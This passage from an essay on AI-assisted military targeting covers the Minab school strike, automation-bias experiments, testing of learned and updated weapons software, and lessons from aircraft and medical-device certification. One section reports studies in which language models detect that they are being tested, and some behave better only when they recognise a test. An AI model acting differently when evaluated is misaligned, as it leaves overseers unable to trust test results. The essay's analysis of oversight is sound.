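Several people had apparently noticed the danger. An intelligence analyst had seen changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note was in a system not connected to the one used for targeting, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that officials bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again. An official told CNN, in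 a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats using outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, as Article 57 requires. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

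The UN mission also found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without sufficiently verifying it, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission judged that the failure to verify the target went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness, Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and President Trump has denied that the United States was responsible.

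The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in the town of Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out that attack, so there is no public account of who approved it or whether AI played a part.

### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

Reports conflict on AI's role in the error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but also says that AI's role is unclear and human error is the most likely cause.

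Later reporting attributes a larger role to AI. In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that investigation, but its headline mentions only AI. By mid-October the review was nearly finished, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not come out before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

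These accounts may be compatible. People failed to update the file, and software may then have moved the target from the file to an approved strike so quickly that nobody examined it again. In that case, AI left analysts less time to find an error that people had made. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Lawfare argues that the fault lies with the Pentagon's practices, not the presence of AI. This fits what is known of Minab, where a computer of any speed would have used the same outdated entry unless somebody had set it to look for newer evidence.

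### Experiments on automation bias

Cases like these cannot show how often people accept a machine's mistake, because investigators rarely study the approvals that turned out well. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know the right answers and choose when the machine is wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the suggestion to either a human analyst or an AI system, and described it with varying degrees of confidence. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Whether participants changed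 their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and their confidence in themselves.

The participants were members of the public, not trained officers, and no lives depended on their decisions, so the result may not carry over to armed forces. If it does, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust AI systems more without teaching them when to doubt those systems.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another.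 Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

Professional experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but not reliably enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the researchers gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Although all of them were trained for this task, even the most experienced misclassified more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

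A common remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. Holbrook's participants, however, answered first and still deferred to the robot. Answering first therefore seems to help but cannot guarantee a substantive approval, especially when people are unsure of their answer and can revise it.

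None of these experiments reproduces a targeting cell in wartime. Officers may be more careful when lives depend on them, but they also face fatigue, superiors who want more targets, and systems that are usually right. Experiments lasting about an hour can hardly imitate these conditions. The studies give armed forces a reason to measure how often their own operators catch errors instead of assuming that approval catches them.

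### Should oversight move to the institution?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green found that people often cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a wrong recommendation. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking them. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame for the agency's decision to adopt the system.

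Green would therefore move the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Under this standard, the army would have had to show how many of the wrong names on Lavender's list, about 10% of the total, a 20-second check removed. If the check removed almost none, the army could not have counted it as a safeguard when deciding whether the list was accurate enough to use. For Maven, the Pentagon would have to show that reviewers could find outdated entries while working at the pace of the first day.

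Green wrote about civilian agencies, whereas armed forces cannot publish target lists or the exact limits of their weapons. But a legislature or an independent testing office could examine the evidence in secret, and a military could publish error rates without revealing targets. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also attribute the problem partly to organizations, as well as to technical design and users.

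Institutions can fail too, as they reportedly did at Minab through unconnected databases, ignored warnings and cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. An outside reviewer might have found these problems before the war, but once the missiles were ready, only somebody who compared the school's database entry with a current picture could have kept it off that day's target list. Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on untested approvals, but it doesn't justify abolishing approvals altogether, because an armed force that put all its effort into rules and audits would still need a way to discover, before a particular strike, that a building had become a school.

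## Why do learned and updated systems weaken judgment made at design time?

At Minab, a building had changed since analysts described it. A weapon whose software learns or receives updates can also change after people have approved it. Even if the weapon stays the same, its designers may not know exactly what it has learned to attack.

### Written rules and learned ones

Another officer can read an Aegis captain's rule for automatic fire and see, without firing anything, whether it excludes an airliner at cruising height. Large sets of written rules can also hide mistakes, but once someone notices a mistake, they can usually trace it to a particular condition that somebody chose.

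Engineers can hardly write such a rule for recognizing a tank in a photograph, because a tank looks different from every angle and under mud, nets or snow. Instead they collect thousands of pictures, label the ones that show tanks, and run a program that adjusts millions of numerical settings until the software's answers match the labels. They never state what makes something a tank. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on churned-up ground, the software may come to rely partly on the ground, and may then misclassify a tractor in a ploughed field as a tank.

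The designers still exercise real judgment. They choose the pictures, check the labels and decide how to weigh different mistakes. Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a vehicle is a tank, and the designers consider a wrongful strike 99 times as bad as a missed tank. The weapon should then attack only if

*p* > 99 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.99

People made that moral judgment in advance, and anyone with access to the design can inspect it. But it protects civilians only if the vehicles the software rates as 99% likely to be tanks really are tanks 99 times in 100. That depends on what the software learned from the pictures.

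The Pentagon's senior reviewers can read a written rule for choosing targets, but for learned software they have to rely mostly on test results. Even testers typically have a set of test data but no access to the training data or the design choices, according to *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026).

### When the battlefield differs from the test

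Software that does well in tests may perform poorly in use if the test data leave out important conditions. Engineers call a difference between the test data and the data met in use a distribution shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when software tested on summer photographs is used in snow. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, but each kind looks the same. In a concept shift, the same picture comes to mean something different, for example because enemy troops have started driving the white pickup trucks that farmers use.

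A label shift, here a change in the share of vehicles that are military, can make a good test result misleading even if the software and the look of the vehicles stay the same. Suppose the software flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If half the vehicles in the test are military, only about 2% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If only one vehicle in 100 is military where the software is used, about 68% of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

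An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Suppose a certain pattern of camouflage netting makes the software miss a tank, and the pattern appears in one test picture in 10,000. Testers will probably dismiss the problem as negligible. But an enemy who captures a drone and discovers the weakness can put that netting on every tank, so the software fails in every attack. Decoys could also draw strikes onto worthless targets. Testers can check for tricks like these, but only the ones they think of.

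States argued about this problem in Geneva, where the chair's draft no longer required simulations to be "realistic" or environments to be "variable". Australia wanted "realistic" put back, according to a United Nations transcript. Two research institutes, one of them at Utrecht University, warned that without "variable" the text would allow tests in a narrow range of environments unlike those of actual use. Britain thought simulations were unnecessary where developers could establish the expected performance by other means.

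### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a perfectly representative test needs many trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers find the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

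The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the drone in the patrol box wrongly engaged one civilian vehicle in 1,000 instead of one in 50, it would make about 0.05 wrongful engagements a day instead of 0.96. To support a claim that the error rate is one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no wrongful engagements, or about 4,700 if there is one.

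The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames of video that show the same ten lorries are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and after ten trials without a failure, a failure rate of 26% is still plausible. A good average also does not guarantee good results in every condition. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain and ten of vehicle make 200 combinations, so 3,000 trials spread evenly provide only 15 for each. A weapon that always fails in one combination would fail about 15 of those trials, but it could pass every trial if testers left that combination out.

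Simulations can supply millions of trials, and AI can write the test cases, but the results apply to the battlefield only as far as the simulation resembles it.

### What an update does to the evidence

Those 3,000 trials are evidence about one version of the software. If engineers change only the colours on the operator's map, nearly all of the evidence still applies. But retraining the software that recognizes targets may change any of its millions of settings. Training on desert pictures can make it worse at recognizing tanks in forests, even if nobody changed anything specific to forests.

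Testers can rerun recorded cases on the new version within hours, and they should. But if engineers have repeatedly corrected the software until it passes those cases, passing them again proves little about how it will handle new ones. The Department of Defense also requires testers to look for new "operating states" after a change. This requirement suits software whose behaviour engineers can describe as a set of states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. But a retrained weapon may have the same states and track different vehicles.

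Crews also lose some of the familiarity that, according to Horowitz and Scharre, gives them control of a weapon they cannot recall. An update may halve the number of mistakes but also change where they occur. A crew that had learned to distrust the software near rivers may not know that it now makes mistakes near railway yards instead.

Retraining in the field makes this worse. A weapon that learns from its own strikes needs feedback on which strikes were right. If it counts every destroyed vehicle as a confirmed tank, mistakenly destroying an aid lorry will make it more likely to attack the next one. Drones that learn separately will also come to behave differently from each other and from the version that officials approved.

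*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines software agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may keep a memory between tasks. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. An agent with a memory may behave differently from one week to the next without an announced update. Small errors can also accumulate, because each step starts from the result of the last. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes the whole chain correctly only about 61% of the time.

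Richard and colleagues conclude that tests of such systems can meet every procedural requirement and still not justify conclusions about how the systems will behave in the field. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing" throughout the network's development and use.

### New models every month

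Armed forces increasingly use general-purpose AI models that commercial vendors train and replace on their own schedule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions May 2026 agreements with eight companies to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered officials to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of their public release.

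To run 3,000 trials in those 30 days, testers would have to complete 100 a day. That is easy for questions with known answers but much harder for exercises in which officers work with the model. The next version may also arrive soon after testers finish. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

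Quick updates can be justified, because old software has faults too, and an enemy who has learned to fool it will keep doing so until someone replaces it. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI weapons on new data. But an update that corrects a known weakness is easier to test than one a force adopts because a vendor has released a newer model, since testers at least know what the correction is supposed to do and can check whether it works.

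### Models that recognize tests

Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way outside the test. A simple image classifier in a drone cannot deliberately change its behavior during a test. Large language models, which generate text and now help to rank targets and compare plans, could do so because they can often detect when they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could distinguish tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When a random test record was compared with a random real one, the models rated the test record as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The records came from chat and coding,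 so military tests might be easier or harder to recognize.

A model may recognize a test without acting on that recognition. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to suppress that awareness, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Some of its good behaviour in those tests had apparently depended on recognizing them.

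Other results suggest that recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues added statements of test awareness to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. However, a model may recognize a test without writing that it has, and editing its written reasoning would not reveal this.

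The effect seems to be real in some models and small or absent in others, so testers cannot assume that it will be negligible in a new model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the intended goals, because the model mentioned being tested so often. Three thousand trials without a failure limit the plausible failure rate only for situations that the model treats the same way as those trials. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models can recognize it as a test. Armed forces could also replay records of real operations, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual use.

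### Rules for changes

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

By September 2026 some delegations wanted to delete the rule on reviewing modifications. Ukraine, Spain and Peru defended it as a safeguard. Britain preferred to require a review after any change with a "material" impact, which it considered a more familiar standard for the lawyers who review weapons. Whatever the wording, somebody has to measure a change's impact before deciding whether it needs a review. With learned software, the size of a change is a poor guide to its impact, since a small adjustment to the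 settings may change the classification of thousands of vehicles near the borderline between "tank" and "not a tank". A force would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the cases where the results differ.

Israel objected to the rule on mission parameters because it thought software could lawfully update itself within preset limits. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel proposed forbidding only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war).

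Israel is right that many updates do not need an officer's approval, such as a drone changing its route around a storm or adjusting its camera to failing light. The draft would probably not have required approval for these, since it covered only significant changes to mission parameters. But Israel's wording would forbid a change only if it led to a violation, and nobody can know whether it will until a person has assessed the change or the weapon has already struck something. That wording works well where engineers can state the limits and test the whole range between them, such as a search height of 200 to 500 metres, but it works badly for target recognition. The instruction "attack tanks" may stay the same while retraining changes which vehicles the software counts as tanks, and a state could then argue that no mission parameter had changed.

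States could allow small automatic changes but require a person to approve any change that affects which objects a weapon will attack. They could also approve a specified kind of change in advance, along with the tests it must pass, as regulators already do for some medical devices.

To investigate a mistake after several updates, people also need to know which version was running and what data it had learned from. Britain told the Geneva meeting that the usual technical meaning of "traceable" is that this history can be reconstructed. Human Rights Watch had already protested when an earlier draft dropped the word, and the final report doesn't include it either.

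The core US rules for buying software include little about when to accept a system whose performance varies with conditions, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers much of what they omit.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose independent office oversees realistic testing by the military services. The office sets standards for testing changes made to a weapon after its initial operational tests and for collecting data once it is in service. This work grows if weapons change more often.

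The office has shrunk instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts in May 2025, saying some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of good systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 to 173, but each post still covers nearly four programmes instead of three.

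GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that weapons could reach the troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to a letter published by Senator Warren (2026). The letter puts the 2025 budget cut at almost 80%. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but this year's request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

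The cuts weaken the check by people who have no stake in fielding the weapon, though the services still run their own tests. Outsiders have also lost a way to judge the results, because the office removed its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

### What designers can still settle

Sometimes people can only exercise judgment in advance. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's defence laboratory, point out that an enemy may cut communications, a threat may arrive too fast, or there may be more systems than people can supervise. They add that people must then account beforehand for the legal and ethical situations that may come up.

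Designers can do this most reliably with limits that do not depend on learning. A separate, simple program can check each proposed strike against the permitted area, the time remaining and the number of strikes already made, and block any strike that breaks a limit. People can read and test that program, and it works the same way even if the recognition software changes or a language model behaves differently outside tests. Richard and colleagues include such runtime constraints among the narrower claims that testers may still be able to support, along with a bounded mission and measured variation between runs. But the program can't tell whether a vehicle inside the permitted area is an ambulance.

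Designers can also freeze the software for the length of a mission, so that a commander at least knows which version is running. They can choose not to use learning for functions that a written rule or a person performs well enough.

Officials can attach conditions to their approval. They can limit it to one version of the software, to the terrain and seasons that testers covered, and to a fixed period, and name an officer who must withdraw it if later evidence undermines it. Suppose tests supported a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, at least one mistake would occur in the first 100 engagements about 10% of the time, so a single mistake would be unremarkable. Two or more would occur only about once in 215 such runs. An officer who sees two should suspend the approval without waiting to learn whether the enemy, the weather or the last update caused them.

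## What can aircraft and medical device certification teach?

Civil aviation regulators approve a design under stated conditions and withdraw approval if later evidence shows the design is unsafe. An officer who suspends a weapon's approval after two mistakes would be following the same practice. Aviation and medicine have the best-developed systems for making such judgments in advance, and regulators in both fields are now adapting them to software that learns.

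### How regulators approve an aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, its manufacturer must obtain a type certificate, which approves the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one after the manufacturer shows, through analysis, ground tests and flights, that the design meets the safety rules. This can take five years for a major project.

The rules for large passenger aircraft allow a failure to happen less often the more harm it would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety, sets out the following scale:

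| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious injuries or deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

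The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each way a catastrophe could happen, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators want system failures to cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, so if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. By the same arithmetic as for weapon trials, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to do that. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the aircraft's parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

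That result depends entirely on independence, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With rare exceptions, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. The FAA also expects the numbers to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it.

Software needs a different approach, because a mistake in the code is present on every flight. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on development assurance, a planned series of checks for mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code. The checks get stricter as the potential harm from a malfunction increases. The industry standard DO-178 has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level A, testers must show, among other things, that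 each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

Checking that tests have run every part of the code would suit an Aegis captain's rules for automatic fire, but it reveals little about software that learned to recognize tanks from pictures. Processing a single picture can run nearly all of that software's code, while its mistakes lie in the millions of numbers it learned.

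An aircraft is approved only for the speeds, weights and other conditions in which the manufacturer has shown it to be safe, and the flight manual states these limits. After approval, manufacturers must still report certain defects, and the FAA can ground the fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify aircraft or change how crews fly them.

This system has worked very well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The review, by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined a case in which the system had failed.

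### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions rare in airline flights, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The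 Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessments were not consistently updated to reflect these changes.

MCAS took its data from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who also certified designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead the software, but Boeing kept the design.

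Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, typically reacting within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA. On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

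American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The FAA had reserved approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both to Boeing in the final months before certification. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of one because of errors and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft on 8 March.

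On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021).

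Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of MCAS's wider role, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. The FAA's certification engineers told government investigators that they had not known of the change, but the investigators found that FAA employees involved in the test flights had, according to Courthouse News. Both accounts can be true, because the people who knew about the change were not the ones who had to approve its safety.

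The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Officials conducting the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons could likewise complete every step without knowing that engineers had changed the software since the tests under review.

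The Joint Authorities Technical Review blames the FAA's limited knowledge of MCAS, which left it unable to check Boeing's work independently, rather than delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. It also mentions signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who certified the aircraft. The rule for modified aircraft was another weakness. Because the FAA approved the MAX as a change to the original 737, certified in 1967, its reviewers examined the changed parts and the areas they affected but did not have to analyse every interaction across the aircraft. A force that reviews only the changed part of a weapon's software similarly risks missing interactions with the rest of the system.

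Congress tightened the system in a law enacted on 27 December 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee notes. But influence had remained a problem during the repairs. An investigation by the committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The earlier assumption about that reaction time had already proved wrong.

### Approving later updates to medical software

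The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most other devices that need review, the company uses a route called 510(k) and shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

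A significant change normally requires a new submission, which is awkward for software that improves with each batch of data. The FDA therefore lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), companies can use such plans in all three routes, and once the FDA authorizes a plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new application.

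Suppose hospital software flags possible strokes on adults' brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain the software for a new scanner model if the new version detects at least 90% of strokes in scans that were not used to develop it and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to extend the software to children, because the FDA never considered that use.

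If the new version detects 270 of 300 strokes in the test, it meets the 90% threshold, but its true detection rate could plausibly be between 86% and 93%. The FDA and the company must therefore agree in advance how many scans the test needs and how much uncertainty to accept.

Armed forces could use similar plans for weapons. Officials might approve retraining a drone's software to recognize the same tanks in snow if it passes specified tests, but require a new review before it could recognize lorries. This would answer much of Israel's objection that people should not have to approve every update.

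However, the plan works in medicine because doctors can usually find out later, from further scans and the patient's symptoms, whether someone had a stroke. Armed forces often cannot find out what a drone hit, so they may lack the correct answers needed to test a retrained version.

The same problem limits what recall data can show. In the United States, a recall may mean removing a device from use or just correcting it, such as by a software update, and companies begin most recalls themselves. The records cover defects that somebody noticed, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing how often people used the device. Software that misses one stroke in ten may never appear in the records if hospitals do not trace missed strokes back to it. A device with few recalls may therefore be reliable, or it may have faults that people rarely detect.

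The incident repository the Senate wants the Pentagon to create would have the same weakness unless the military also counted engagements. Ten mistaken strikes would be alarming in 100 engagements, but in 100,000 they might be fewer than human crews make.

### Rules for machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along than most regulators in writing rules for machine learning, but it has not finished. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

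In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At level 0, AI processes information without being linked to any decision. At level 1, it helps a person gather information or decide. At level 2, it acts under human oversight, and at level 3, it may act with little or no human involvement at the time. The agency published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and a proposed new edition in June 2026.

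EASA would require companies to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and to show that it performs reliably there and that its training data represent those conditions. Companies would also have to watch for declining performance after the system enters service. This addresses the weakness of DO-178, because EASA's assessment covers the data and the learning process.

EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and wants companies to show that the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It would exempt some AI tools from separate approval if a person fully and independently verifies their output. That test would be demanding for targeting, and the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's list would have failed it.

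The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It proposed starting with lower-risk uses and distinguished software that stops learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn. The roadmap set no new standard, so a manufacturer that wants to use machine learning in an airliner still has to satisfy the ordinary system safety rules.

### Does the comparison hold for weapons?

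The FAA and the FDA review products that other organizations use, but an armed force commonly writes the requirements for a weapon, pays for it, tests it and uses it. Its reviewers may be conscientious, but they work for an organization that wants the weapon. Even formal separation can fail if the regulator depends on the company for its information, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Armed forces can create a partly separate regulator within their own ranks. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The authority regulates whether military aircraft are safe to fly. A defence ministry could have a similar body also regulate whether their weapons strike the right targets, which the British authority does not do.

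A military product can be safer than its civilian counterpart. Before the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted a version of MCAS to the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The 737 MAX had none of these safeguards. But the tanker's crew were the people most at risk if MCAS failed, whereas those most at risk from a mistaken strike are usually foreign civilians, who have no say in how the weapon is tested.

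Civil aviation also learns from its failures unusually well. Investigators recover flight recorders and wreckage, and outsiders can examine their conclusions. The committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held five hearings, and representatives of China and the European Union sat on the technical review. No government would give foreign rivals that access to a weapon. The Pentagon has so far withheld even its own review of the Minab school strike. A legislature or an inspector with security clearance could examine failures in secret, but this would remove the check that foreign regulators provided when they grounded the MAX before the United States did.

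Grounding a fleet is also harder in war. When the FAA grounded the MAX, airlines lost money, but passengers were safer. If a navy switches off its automatic missile defences after a mistake, the next missile may kill the crew. This risk is a reason to limit a suspension to the conditions in which the fault occurs, if investigators can identify them. It is a weaker reason to keep using drones that hunt for vehicles near a town, since an army can usually attack those vehicles by other means.

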